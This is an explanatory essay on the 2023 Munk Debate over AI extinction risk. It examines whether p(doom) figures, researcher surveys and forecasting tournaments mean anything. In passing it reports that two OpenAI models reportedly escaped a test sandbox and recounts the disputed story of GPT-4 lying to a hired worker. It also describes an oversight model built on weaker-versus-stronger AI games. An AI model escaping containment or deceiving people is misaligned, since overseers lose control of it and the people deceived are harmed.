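# Putting a number on extinction risk from AI: Tegmark's demand and Mitchell's refusal at the Munk Debate

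## What did Tegmark ask for, and what did Mitchell answer?

AI researchers disagree about whether their field poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. The dispute reached a wide public in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Many participants now state their view as a percentage, informally called p(doom), which is their probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They often don't say which catastrophe they mean or by what date.

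On 22 June 2023, four scientists debated before a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Munk Debates, a Canadian series that has staged public debates since 2008, set the resolution: "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Tegmark is an MIT physicist who studies machine learning, and earlier that year he had helped lead a public call for a pause in AI development. Bengio founded Mila, Quebec's AI institute. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, and he and Bengio had both won the Turing Award, the top prize in computing. Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who studies AI and cognitive science.

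The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, took his definition of existential risk from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, paraphrases it as covering the premature extinction of Earth's intelligent life and the permanent destruction of its potential for desirable development. Mitchell used a narrower definition. In an interview Griffiths recorded with her before the debate (The Hub, 2023), she described an existential risk as something that would "essentially kill off all of humanity".

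The difference matters for one of the three dangers Tegmark described in his interview. Besides rogue AI and malicious use, he feared that companies, armies and governments would hand their decisions to machines because rivals who did so would otherwise beat them, until people no longer controlled their own future. Bostrom's definition could cover that outcome even if everyone survived it. When Griffiths put a version of the scenario to Mitchell, she said she saw no evidence for it.

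"Probability" can also mean two things here. An observed frequency is a count, such as how many of a year's flights crashed. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something, which can include an event that has never happened. Estimates for asteroid strikes come close to observed frequencies, because craters and surveys of the sky show roughly how often large bodies hit the Earth. Nobody can count the civilisations that built superintelligence and see how many survived, so any figure for extinction through AI is a degree of belief. A person can back that figure with evidence and revise it when the evidence changes, so it isn't arbitrary, but two people can hold very different figures without either having miscounted.

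### The exchange on odds

Tegmark asked the con side about odds twice. In his rebuttal, according to Video Highlight, he wanted them to discuss how probable superhuman AI was and how they would keep its goals in line with human ones. In the open discussion he put it to LeCun and Mitchell directly: how likely was it that machines would replace humans at most tasks within 20 years, and what was their plan for the three dangers? He had also asked for extraordinary evidence that AI was not a threat, which placed the burden of proof on the people denying the resolution. (The summary garbles names and often omits who is speaking, so it is a guide to the order of the exchange and not to anyone's wording.)

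The odds in that question are the odds of a capability arriving by a date. The odds of a catastrophe are a separate quantity. Leaving aside disasters that weaker AI might cause, and keeping the same date throughout, the connection is:

chance of catastrophe = chance of superhuman AI × chance of catastrophe if superhuman AI arrives

The probability of superhuman AI is easy to confuse with the probability of an existential risk from it. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?*, tabulated the speakers' positions on the online forum LessWrong and at first listed 10 to 50% as Bengio's probability of an existential risk. Bengio corrected him in the comments. The range was for superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands among reinforcement-learning researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety.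 If such AI had a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe would be 1 to 5%.

The distinction also separates the two people on the con side. LeCun expected machines to reach and surpass human-level intelligence eventually, but denied that they would be dangerous. He told The Hub that making AI safe was an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe, and that if it proved impossible, "we're just not going to build it". Mitchell doubted that superhuman AI would arrive in the foreseeable future. If both had given the same tiny probability of catastrophe, they would have had different reasons, and their answers to Tegmark's question about the next 20 years might have shown that.

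According to von Wendt, LeCun said an AI catastrophe was as likely as an asteroid wiping out humanity. Tegmark, who later asked AI companies to calculate such odds themselves, put the odds for the asteroid at 1 in 100 million. Mitchell refused to give a number.

Von Wendt doesn't record whether Tegmark's figure was per year or per century, but it was most likely per year. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate: confusions and possible cruxes*, cites an analysis in *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, that puts the chance of extinction by asteroid or comet at around 1 in a million over the next century. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 100 million a year, which matches Tegmark's figure. If Tegmark meant per century, his figure would be a hundred times lower than Ord's.

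Von Wendt's table puts Tegmark's own estimate above 10%, again with no date. That is at least ten million times the asteroid risk of 1 in 100 million a year, and at least a hundred thousand times the same risk added up over a century. The period changes the size of the gap, but the two sides are far apart whichever one is chosen. The asteroid figure also looks firmer than it is in this setting. Its precision comes from astronomical evidence that has no bearing on AI, so here it shows only how unworried LeCun was.

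The table's entry for Mitchell, "negligible", is von Wendt's reading, and so is his remark that she would obviously have gone lower than the asteroid figure. In Video Highlight's summary, someone on the con side calls it hard to assign a probability, won't claim that the risk is zero, and considers it quite low. The summary doesn't name the speaker, but it was very probably Mitchell, because the same passage argues that attention is limited and that talk of existential risk draws it away from disinformation and bias, which was her theme all evening and not LeCun's. The statement also fits her interview with Griffiths, in which she said that if someone asked her what AI would be like 500 years from now, "There's no way I could possibly answer."

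If that attribution is right, Mitchell declined to give a figure but judged the risk to be low, though not zero, in the foreseeable future.

*Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a later LessWrong post, quotes LeCun's word "negligible" beside a line of Tegmark's, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent." Both can be right, since a chance of 1 in 100 million is not zero and most people would call it negligible. With eight billion people alive, a yearly risk of that size means an average of 80 deaths a year, and governments would not halt an industry over that. The resolution didn't set a threshold for how large the risk had to be. If any risk above zero is enough, as Tegmark's line implies, then asteroids pose an existential threat too, and the pro side wins without showing anything particular about AI. The con side wins by LeCun's standard only if the risk really is negligible, which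 is the point in dispute.

### Mitchell's grounds

Mitchell's main complaint on stage was that the other side had no scientific evidence. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes her as saying that one could recognise the advances in AI without "extrapolating to unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI". In a more detailed explanation to The Hub, she argued that people have bodies and have intervened in the world since they were babies, and that much of what they learn that way never gets into text. Language models train passively on text, so she doubted that they could have the same kind of knowledge. She also said they had no desires and "no agency of their own".

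Mitchell gave an example of the press getting this wrong. The *New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep programs out, and lied to the worker about why. Mitchell looked into it and found that the model could not access the web. A person had prompted it along the way, suggested using a hired worker and typed everything in.

That is a fair criticism of a story that many people took as evidence of danger. But it concerns a system from 2023, and the pro side's case did not depend on that system. Tegmark's question was about the next 20 years, and Bengio told the same interviewer that he did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself.

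Mitchell had other arguments about future machines, including that a "dumb superintelligence" is a contradiction. In the familiar scenario, people ask an AI to fix climate change and it does so by exterminating them. Mitchell argued that a machine smarter than humans in every respect would have the common sense to know that this was not what they meant. The pro side replied that greater intelligence would not make an AI care about humans. Her argument rules out an AI that misunderstands an instruction, but not one that understands it and pursues something else.

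Mitchell told The Hub that misuse by bad actors was the only plausible route to catastrophe, but she didn't believe in that one either, because complex societies are resilient as well as fragile and an attacker would have to get through many layers of institutions and technology. According to Video Highlight, she added on stage that terrorists can already find instructions for weapons online, with or without AI. Whether AI would make such attacks much easier is an empirical question, and neither side presented measurements.

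Mitchell also pointed to the field's record. She said people had made similar predictions about superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 1960s, and the predictions had failed. This is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but researchers have also expected progress to be slower than it was. Tegmark had told The Hub that only three years earlier most AI researchers thought machines were decades away from mastering language and passing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation. This record supports wide uncertainty about when superhuman AI will come much more than it supports the view that such AI is far away.

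Her last reason was that talk of extinction does harm. She thought it took attention from damage that AI was already doing or soon would, such as disinformation, bias and lost jobs, and could deprive people of the benefits of AI in science and medicine. She compared it to unfounded fears about vaccines leading to calls to restrict them. She also thought that some researchers believed their own speculations too strongly, and that claiming to have built something able to destroy humanity made for "great marketing". Byrnes observed that she raised the point about diversion in both her opening and closing statements. The point may well be correct, but it is about where attention should go, and the chance of a catastrophe is the same whether or not people talk about it. It supports Mitchell's side of the resolution only if the listener already thinks that chance is low.

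### The vote

The side that shifts more of the audience's votes its way wins a Munk debate. Before the speeches, 67% of voters supported the resolution, 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands. Von Wendt counted the people visible behind the stage in the video and found almost a tie. The organisers then emailed ballots to ticket buyers. The final tally was 64% for and 36% against, according to a reader who copied it from the debate's web page into the comments on von Wendt's post. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a three-point swing and a win for the con side.

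Little follows from a three-point swing. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but three points is the net change, and many more people could have switched in both directions and cancelled out. The number of people who answered the email is also unknown. If 500 randomly chosen people had answered each ballot, the standard error of the difference would be about three points, as large as the swing. And people who answer an email the next day are not a random sample of the audience.

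Even a reliable vote count would not have measured the quality of the arguments about odds. The resolution set no threshold, so two people who both put the risk at 1% could vote on opposite sides. The economist Joshua Gans attended the debate and wrote about it in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* (2023). He firmly opposed the resolution beforehand and still did afterward, but none of the four speakers had convinced him. He saw the disagreement between Bengio and Mitchell as pessimism against optimism, with no solid evidence that could bring them together. LeCun, who also opposed the resolution, made him "very nervous" about trusting scientists to sort out the problems. Gans had not heard any of the speakers give his own reasons for opposing it, including that a superintelligence would have little to gain from a war with humans.

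## Where do the probabilities come from, and can anyone check them?

Tegmark could have looked up the odds of an asteroid strike, but not his figure of more than 10% for AI. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a critique on that difference in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic: count similar past cases, calculate from a model of how the thing works, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They find no usable cases or model for extinction through AI, which leaves only judgement, and they think governments should not act on that.

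Car insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new event is. A different choice of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They admit that no reference class is ever clearly the correct one, so AI is an extreme case of a common problem.

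To estimate the asteroid odds, astronomers use thousands of small impacts to work out how frequency falls as size rises, then extend the curve to sizes nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to collapse world agriculture, and the curve gives the frequency of impacts above that size. A reader of the essay pointed out that this calculation also has the advantage that it can leave out human action. An estimate for AI has to include it, because people build AI, and the same companies that make it more capable also try to make it controllable.

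### Models of AI risk

Some researchers have built models anyway. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses one that multiplies the chances that four safeguards fail. Technical obstacles might stop AI progress, society might stop it, engineers might give AI acceptable goals, or people might keep it under effective oversight. Catastrophe requires all four to fail:

chance of catastrophe = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails if the first has × chance that the third fails if the first two have × chance that the fourth fails if the other three have

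The rule is correct, and using it requires a forecaster to say where safety is supposed to come from. But the result depends almost entirely on the inputs. If each of the four safeguards has a 50% chance of failing, the result is about 6%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is about 66%. No data exist to choose between those inputs, so the forecaster has to guess four numbers instead of one.

In 2025 Tegmark and three MIT students proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of superintelligence. He put it at about 90% for a race to build such AI. Their model used games between weaker and stronger AI systems to estimate how often the weaker could successfully oversee the stronger. The games produce real frequencies, but using them to predict what would happen to the Earth is a judgement.

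The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, whose colleagues had considered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. According to press accounts, he put the odds at slightly less than 1 in 3 million. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, wrote "three in one million", about nine times higher, and gave it as the limit above which he would have stopped the project. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the physics, later maintained that ignition was impossible. So even the model case for calculating an extinction risk lacks a clear number, although the physics behind it was far firmer than anything available for AI.

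### The surveys of AI researchers

Tegmark and Mitchell were already disputing a survey result weeks before the Munk debate. Tegmark had written in *TIME* that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Mitchell fact-checked the claim on her blog and was not convinced by the survey behind it. Mathias Sundin set out the counts in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. AI Impacts, a research group, had sent its 2022 questionnaire to 4,271 researchers, and 738 replied. Only 162 answered the question that Tegmark used, and 81 of them gave 10% or more. Sundin put the response rate for that question at 4%.

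That part of the criticism is wrong. Katja Grace, who runs the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the organisers show most questions to a random fraction of respondents so that they can ask more questions. In the 2023 survey, which used nearly the same method, 96% of the people who saw a typical question answered it. The relevant response rate in 2022 was therefore 17%. If the 162 were a random draw from the 738, the standard error on "half" would be about four percentage points.

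More seriously, Tegmark mentioned only extinction, but the survey question asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for a small part of what respondents had in mind.

He also used the question with the higher answer. It asked about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10%. A different group answered a broader question, about AI advances causing the same outcome in any way, and their median was 5%. Losing control is one way for AI advances to cause the outcome, so the broader probability can't be lower. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests that the medians differed because different people answered each question and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. People tend to give round numbers, so a few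 respondents can double the median.

In 2023 the organisers wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the broader question in that survey had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 people. A minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so Tegmark's "half" is at the top of that range.

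Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that the organisers paid people to take part, and that 95% of those who began finished. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for the subject probably didn't produce the result. Nobody knows what the other 85% of the invited researchers would have answered, but it would take a strong bias to turn a negligible median into 5%.

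In other surveys, the result can depend heavily on who answers. The self-selected audience at the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the same question before the event.

Even a fair sample of researchers shows only what researchers believe. Grace says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She defends the survey on the narrower ground that it disproved the old claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried.

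The form of the question may matter even more than the sample. Grace reports an experiment by the organisers of a separate forecasting tournament, who gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group gave extinction probabilities nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million, which is below the chance of extinction by asteroid over the next century. Grace doubts that the effect would carry over to her respondents, since someone who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also notes that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. Those are decent reasons, but repeating the experiment on AI researchers would be better evidence.

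### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in late 2022 to get more than quick answers from people. It had 169 participants, according to *Stop trusting the extinction math* by the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026). They included AI experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Over several months, participants wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other, and they could earn money for success.

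The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

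If informed people share evidence that can settle a question, months of argument should bring their estimates closer. The two groups' estimates stayed apart, which suggests that people were mostly reporting what they believed at the start, but doesn't tell us which group was nearer the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more, if they had to trust anyone, because subject experts have often forecast worse than trained forecasters.

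The tournament's short-term forecasts have since given some reason to doubt that preference. When the institute scored them in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. These results are evidence about how fast AI capabilities advance, but participants who underestimated that speed could still have been right, or too pessimistic, about what happens afterwards.

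The institute has also set up a standing panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. Its first three surveys asked about AI progress, adoption, and use in science. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasts like these, provided that the outcome is clear and worth knowing. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question's detailed terms defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

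### Can a track record expose an inflated estimate?

Extinction happens at most once, but that alone doesn't make a probability for it meaningless. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended probabilities for unique events, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him. Every election and every war is unique in some way, yet if a forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred such events and about seventy happen, the forecasts are informative. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting these events carries over to extinction. A forecaster with a superb record on elections would not persuade anyone that aliens will land within a year without giving evidence.

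*Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, a LessWrong post, goes further and argues that such events have no single correct probability. Unlimited computing power would let a reasoner work out the consequences of its starting assumptions more precisely, but would not supply the missing data.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue mathematically that nobody can detect a habit of inflating tail risks, which are risks of very unlikely but very harmful events. They compare two forecasters on events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. With the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better. With the Brier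 score, which uses the squared error, it would take about a trillion.

The huge numbers come from assuming that the two forecasters predict different events, so that most of the difference in their scores is luck in which events each one got. If both forecast the same events, as competitors in a tournament usually do, the luck cancels on the 99% of questions where they give the same probability.

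The following calculation for that case is not Narayanan and Kapoor's. Call the floor ε, here 0.01, and take an event whose true probability p is below it. If the event happens, the accurate forecaster scores worse by ln(ε/p). If it doesn't, the accurate forecaster scores better by about ε − p. Weighting the two results by their chances, and averaging over all values of p from 0 to 1, gives

average lead per forecast ≈ ε²/4

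variance of the lead per forecast ≈ ε²/4

After N forecasts the expected lead is Nε²/4 and its standard deviation is ε√N/2. The lead is z standard deviations above zero when

N ≈ 4z²/ε²

A 95% chance corresponds to z = 1.645, so N is about 108,000. For the Brier score, N is about 81,000. That is still a lot of forecasting, but roughly a thousandth of the first figure and less than a millionth of the second.

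Even this overstates the difficulty, because only about 1,000 of the 108,000 forecasts concern events below 1%. Someone who wanted to catch the cautious forecaster could ask only about such events. Suppose a person gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose real probability is one in a million. If the person's estimates were right, about three of the events should happen and there would be only a 5% chance that none did, but almost certainly none will. A test like this can therefore show whether a forecaster inflates small probabilities in general.

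Still, testing a forecaster on 300 events wouldn't show whether a particular figure for AI is inflated. The events would have to be things like bank failures or freak storms, and a forecaster might judge those well and AI badly, or the reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from the lack of similar cases therefore still holds, and they didn't need the hundred million figure to make it.

They give two other plausible reasons to expect inflated estimates. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment in the AI safety community. They also argue that the logarithmic score penalises underestimates so severely that an unsure forecaster does best to report the high end of a range. They are more accurate in a footnote, where they say the best report is the average. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be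 10% or one in a million should report about 5%. That may look inflated to a person who favours the lower figure, but it follows from the forecaster's uncertainty.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave reasons for underestimation aside, since they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

### September 2026

In September 2026 these estimates reached people who had never heard of p(doom). Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. *Anthropic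 Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Hubinger considered the risk from current systems low.

The number was not unusual. Axios noted that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had estimated 10 to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Other estimates were higher and harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no period stated. It also cites a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023, and saw Hubinger's public support as one thing that set Coxon's apart.

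Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". In her view, it rests only on the speaker's reputation, and combining many hunches still gives only a hunch. Her article also shows how quickly a figure loses its meaning when repeated. She quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later refers to AI destroying humanity by 2030.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, software engineer Jake Gold (2026) argues that when the head of alignment science says "10%", most people take it for an expert estimate backed by data, like an epidemiologist's. He accepts that such numbers can help people compare and revise their beliefs. He also accepts that AI poses serious risks, and he wants researchers to warn the public in words rather than numbers.

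Without a number, "AI could kill all humans" fits a chance of 1 in 100 million as well as a chance of one in two, and nobody can later hold the speaker to it. Tim Harford (2026) recounts in *The problem with P(doom)* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped to organise the 2022 tournament, began asking for numbers and deadlines for this reason. Numbers don't remove all the vagueness. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered her p(doom) of 15% as a sign of optimism, but Narayanan and Kapoor would have wanted a figure about a thousand times lower before calling it optimistic.

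Harford, an economist and columnist, worried less about the lack of data than about the purpose of the forecasts, some of which he saw as small talk or bids for attention. Even an accurate forecast can leave out what matters. Planners at a mainframe manufacturer once carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops. He doubted that swapping estimates was a good way to begin a serious conversation about preventing disaster.

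Harford found one project more promising, a new effort involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters of increasing size, from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. Those systems put the probability of the largest disaster at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Hubinger gives a worse outcome more than twice the 2050 probability, and in less time. Harford thinks the advantage of including smaller disasters is that people can observe them, and they might provide information about the larger ones.

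Astronomers do the same with small impacts. The method works for them because the same physics applies to rocks of every size, but AI harms may not share a common cause. More deepfake fraud would be little evidence about whether people can keep control of a superintelligence. Escapes from test environments might be better evidence. Fortune mentions one in which two OpenAI models reportedly got out of a sandbox, a sealed-off system for testing software, before July 2026.

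## Is it coherent to refuse a number and still dismiss the risk?

Even if no published estimate deserves trust, that doesn't mean the risk is small. Someone who declines to give a probability of extinction from AI may think that no such probability exists, because the event is too unlike anything else for a number to be meaningful. They may instead think that the probability exists but nobody can know it, or that it is too small to be worth working out.

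The con side needed to show that the risk is too small to matter, which doesn't follow from the view that no probability exists or the view that nobody can know it. If no probability exists, "the risk is low" means as little as "the risk is 10%". If the probability can't be known, then nobody can know that it is low. "Too small to matter" is itself a claim about probability, since it puts the figure below some limit, even if the speaker never names the limit.

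Mitchell very likely told the Munk audience that the probability of extinction from AI was hard to assign and also quite low. That is coherent if she could set an upper limit without knowing the exact figure. Nobody knows the exact chance that a particular healthy 30-year-old will die tomorrow, but we can tell from mortality records that it is under 1 in 1,000. For AI, Mitchell relied instead mainly on her premise that superhuman AI was not in prospect.

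### The case for refusing

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. The same year John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* that some probabilities have no numerical value, and that people can rank only some of these. In 1937 he gave the prospect of a European war as an example of an event whose probability no one could calculate: "We simply do not know." The war began two years later, so people's inability to calculate its probability had not been a reason for calm.

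A person who answers "8%" suggests that they have some reason to prefer that number to 2% or 20%. It is hard to see what that reason would be for extinction from AI. Gold points out that nobody has observed such an event and no established field has a record of predicting one.

The question is also incomplete, because the answer depends on what people do about the danger. Byrnes explains this with city fires. An outside observer can say that fires rarely spread through a city, because fire departments and fire codes stop them. The fire chief has to treat the spread of fire as a serious threat, because otherwise it would become one. LeCun reasoned like the observer when he said that engineers would make AI safe, while Tegmark and Bengio reasoned like the chief. They could all have agreed on how dangerous AI would be without precautions and how much precautions would help, and still have given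 different answers to "how likely is it?"

Imprecise probability, which represents a belief by a range instead of one number, suits people in this position. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. The chance of drawing red is exactly 1/3, but the chance of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A person who says "1/3" for both colours hides that the figure for red comes from a count and the figure for black from a guess.

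Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI anywhere from near 0 to 10% can decline to give a single figure. They can't insist that the risk is large, because the bottom of their range is near zero. But they also can't call it negligible, because a 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. To call it negligible, they would need a range with a very low upper end, such as 1 in a billion to 1 in a million, and a good argument for that upper end.

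A person could also refuse completely and let the range run from 0 to 1. The trouble with this is that the person could never learn anything. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, is

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

If the odds before seeing the evidence could be anything from zero to infinity, so could the odds afterward, however strong the evidence is. Mitchell complained that the pro side had no scientific evidence. She presumably thought such evidence could change her mind, so she wasn't leaving the odds completely open when she refused to give a number.

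### Do bets reveal the odds anyway?

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the theory of subjective probability in the 1920s and 1930s, tied it to betting. On this view, a person's probability for an event is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Someone who sells a ticket on rain for 5 cents and a ticket on no rain for 90 cents is sure to lose money, because they take in 95 cents and must pay out $1 whatever the weather. Prices that avoid such losses obey the rules of probability. Since everyone has to act, the argument goes, everyone has odds, including people who refuse to state them.

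That proves less than it seems to, because a person can offer 1 cent for a ticket, refuse to sell one for less than 10 cents, and not trade in between. Nobody can exploit these prices, which amount to a range. Real choices don't always fit a single number either. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described the urn with 90 balls and noted that many people would rather bet on red than on black, which implies that they put the probability of black below 1/3, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which implies that they put it above 1/3.

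Bets on extinction have an added problem, because a ticket that pays $1 after everyone is dead is worth nothing at any probability. Bettors can get round this by paying the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to kill everyone, and Yudkowsky promised to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed elsewhere at 2% above inflation, he would have owed about $129 after 13 years. On money alone, the deal made sense for him only if he put the chance of doom above about 35%. But the interest came to about 5.5% a year, and plenty of people who don't fear AI pay more than that on a credit card, so nobody can work out a probability from the bet without knowing why he took the money.

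### An alien fleet and a flawed argument

Byrnes, who puts the risk of extinction from AI above 10% over 50 years, thinks people can recognize a danger without putting a number on it. He imagines astronomers watching a fleet of alien spaceships come closer to Earth each year. Nobody would have a tested model of what the aliens would do, and he wouldn't want to state a probability that they would wipe people out. But it would clearly be wrong to call the risk "obviously negligible". He thinks that if someone did build a model, perhaps from cases of one species on Earth exterminating another, it would apply about as well to advanced AI.

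This is a good answer to anyone who infers safety from the lack of a model. But in his story the astronomers have already seen the fleet. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, observe that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasion. Governments are right not to, because nobody has seen a fleet. Mitchell's view in 2023 was in effect that nobody had seen a comparable sign of danger from AI.

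Byrnes's other argument is against that view. He doesn't think anyone should be 99% sure that AI researchers are more than 30 years away from any given ability. Thirty years before the debate, deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was an obscure corner of the field. He shares Mitchell's doubts about language models, but researchers are also working on other approaches, and one of those might succeed. He is equally opposed to 99% confidence that an ability will arrive within 30 years. He also thinks 30 years should count as the "foreseeable future", since climate policy routinely looks ahead to 2100.

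Even a small doubt about timing makes the asteroid comparison hard to defend. If there is a 1% chance of superhuman AI within 30 years and a 1% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, the risk is 1 in 10,000, about 300 times the asteroid risk over the same period. The second 1% is only an assumption, but with the same doubt about timing, it would have to be about 1 in 33,000 to bring the risk down to the asteroid's level.

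Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a more general case against tiny probabilities in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which examined the safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. An argument that a disaster is very unlikely may contain a mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

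where P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose a sound argument would imply a risk of 1 in 100 million, there is a 1% chance that it is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.00000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. Almost all of that comes from the possibility of a mistake. Such mistakes happen even in physics. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected a yield of about 6 megatons from the Castle Bravo bomb and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute almost nothing.

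A sceptic can reply that this makes any fantasy worth worrying about. Suppose a man claims he will end the world by magic. If the case against him has a 1% chance of being flawed, and disaster has a 1% chance if it is, he too becomes a 1-in-10,000 threat. The mistake is in the second 1%. If one objection to magic failed, there would still be no reason to expect the man to succeed. If that figure is one in a billion instead, the total goes back to about 1 in 100 million. Somebody has to judge how likely disaster is if the argument fails, because the formula doesn't supply that probability.

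That figure is hard to keep tiny for LeCun's argument. If he was right that machines would surpass people and wrong only in expecting engineers to make them safe, the result would be unsafe superhuman machines.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects instead to how people arrive at predictions of doom. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him saying that they lay out a chain of abstract reasoning and add "one dubious assumption after another". He is right that long chains are weak. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the conclusion has only an 11% chance of holding. But 11% is still a very large chance of extinction. Reducing the risk to 1 in a million, Ord's figure for asteroids and comets over a century, would take about twenty steps at 50% each.

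### Who has to prove what?

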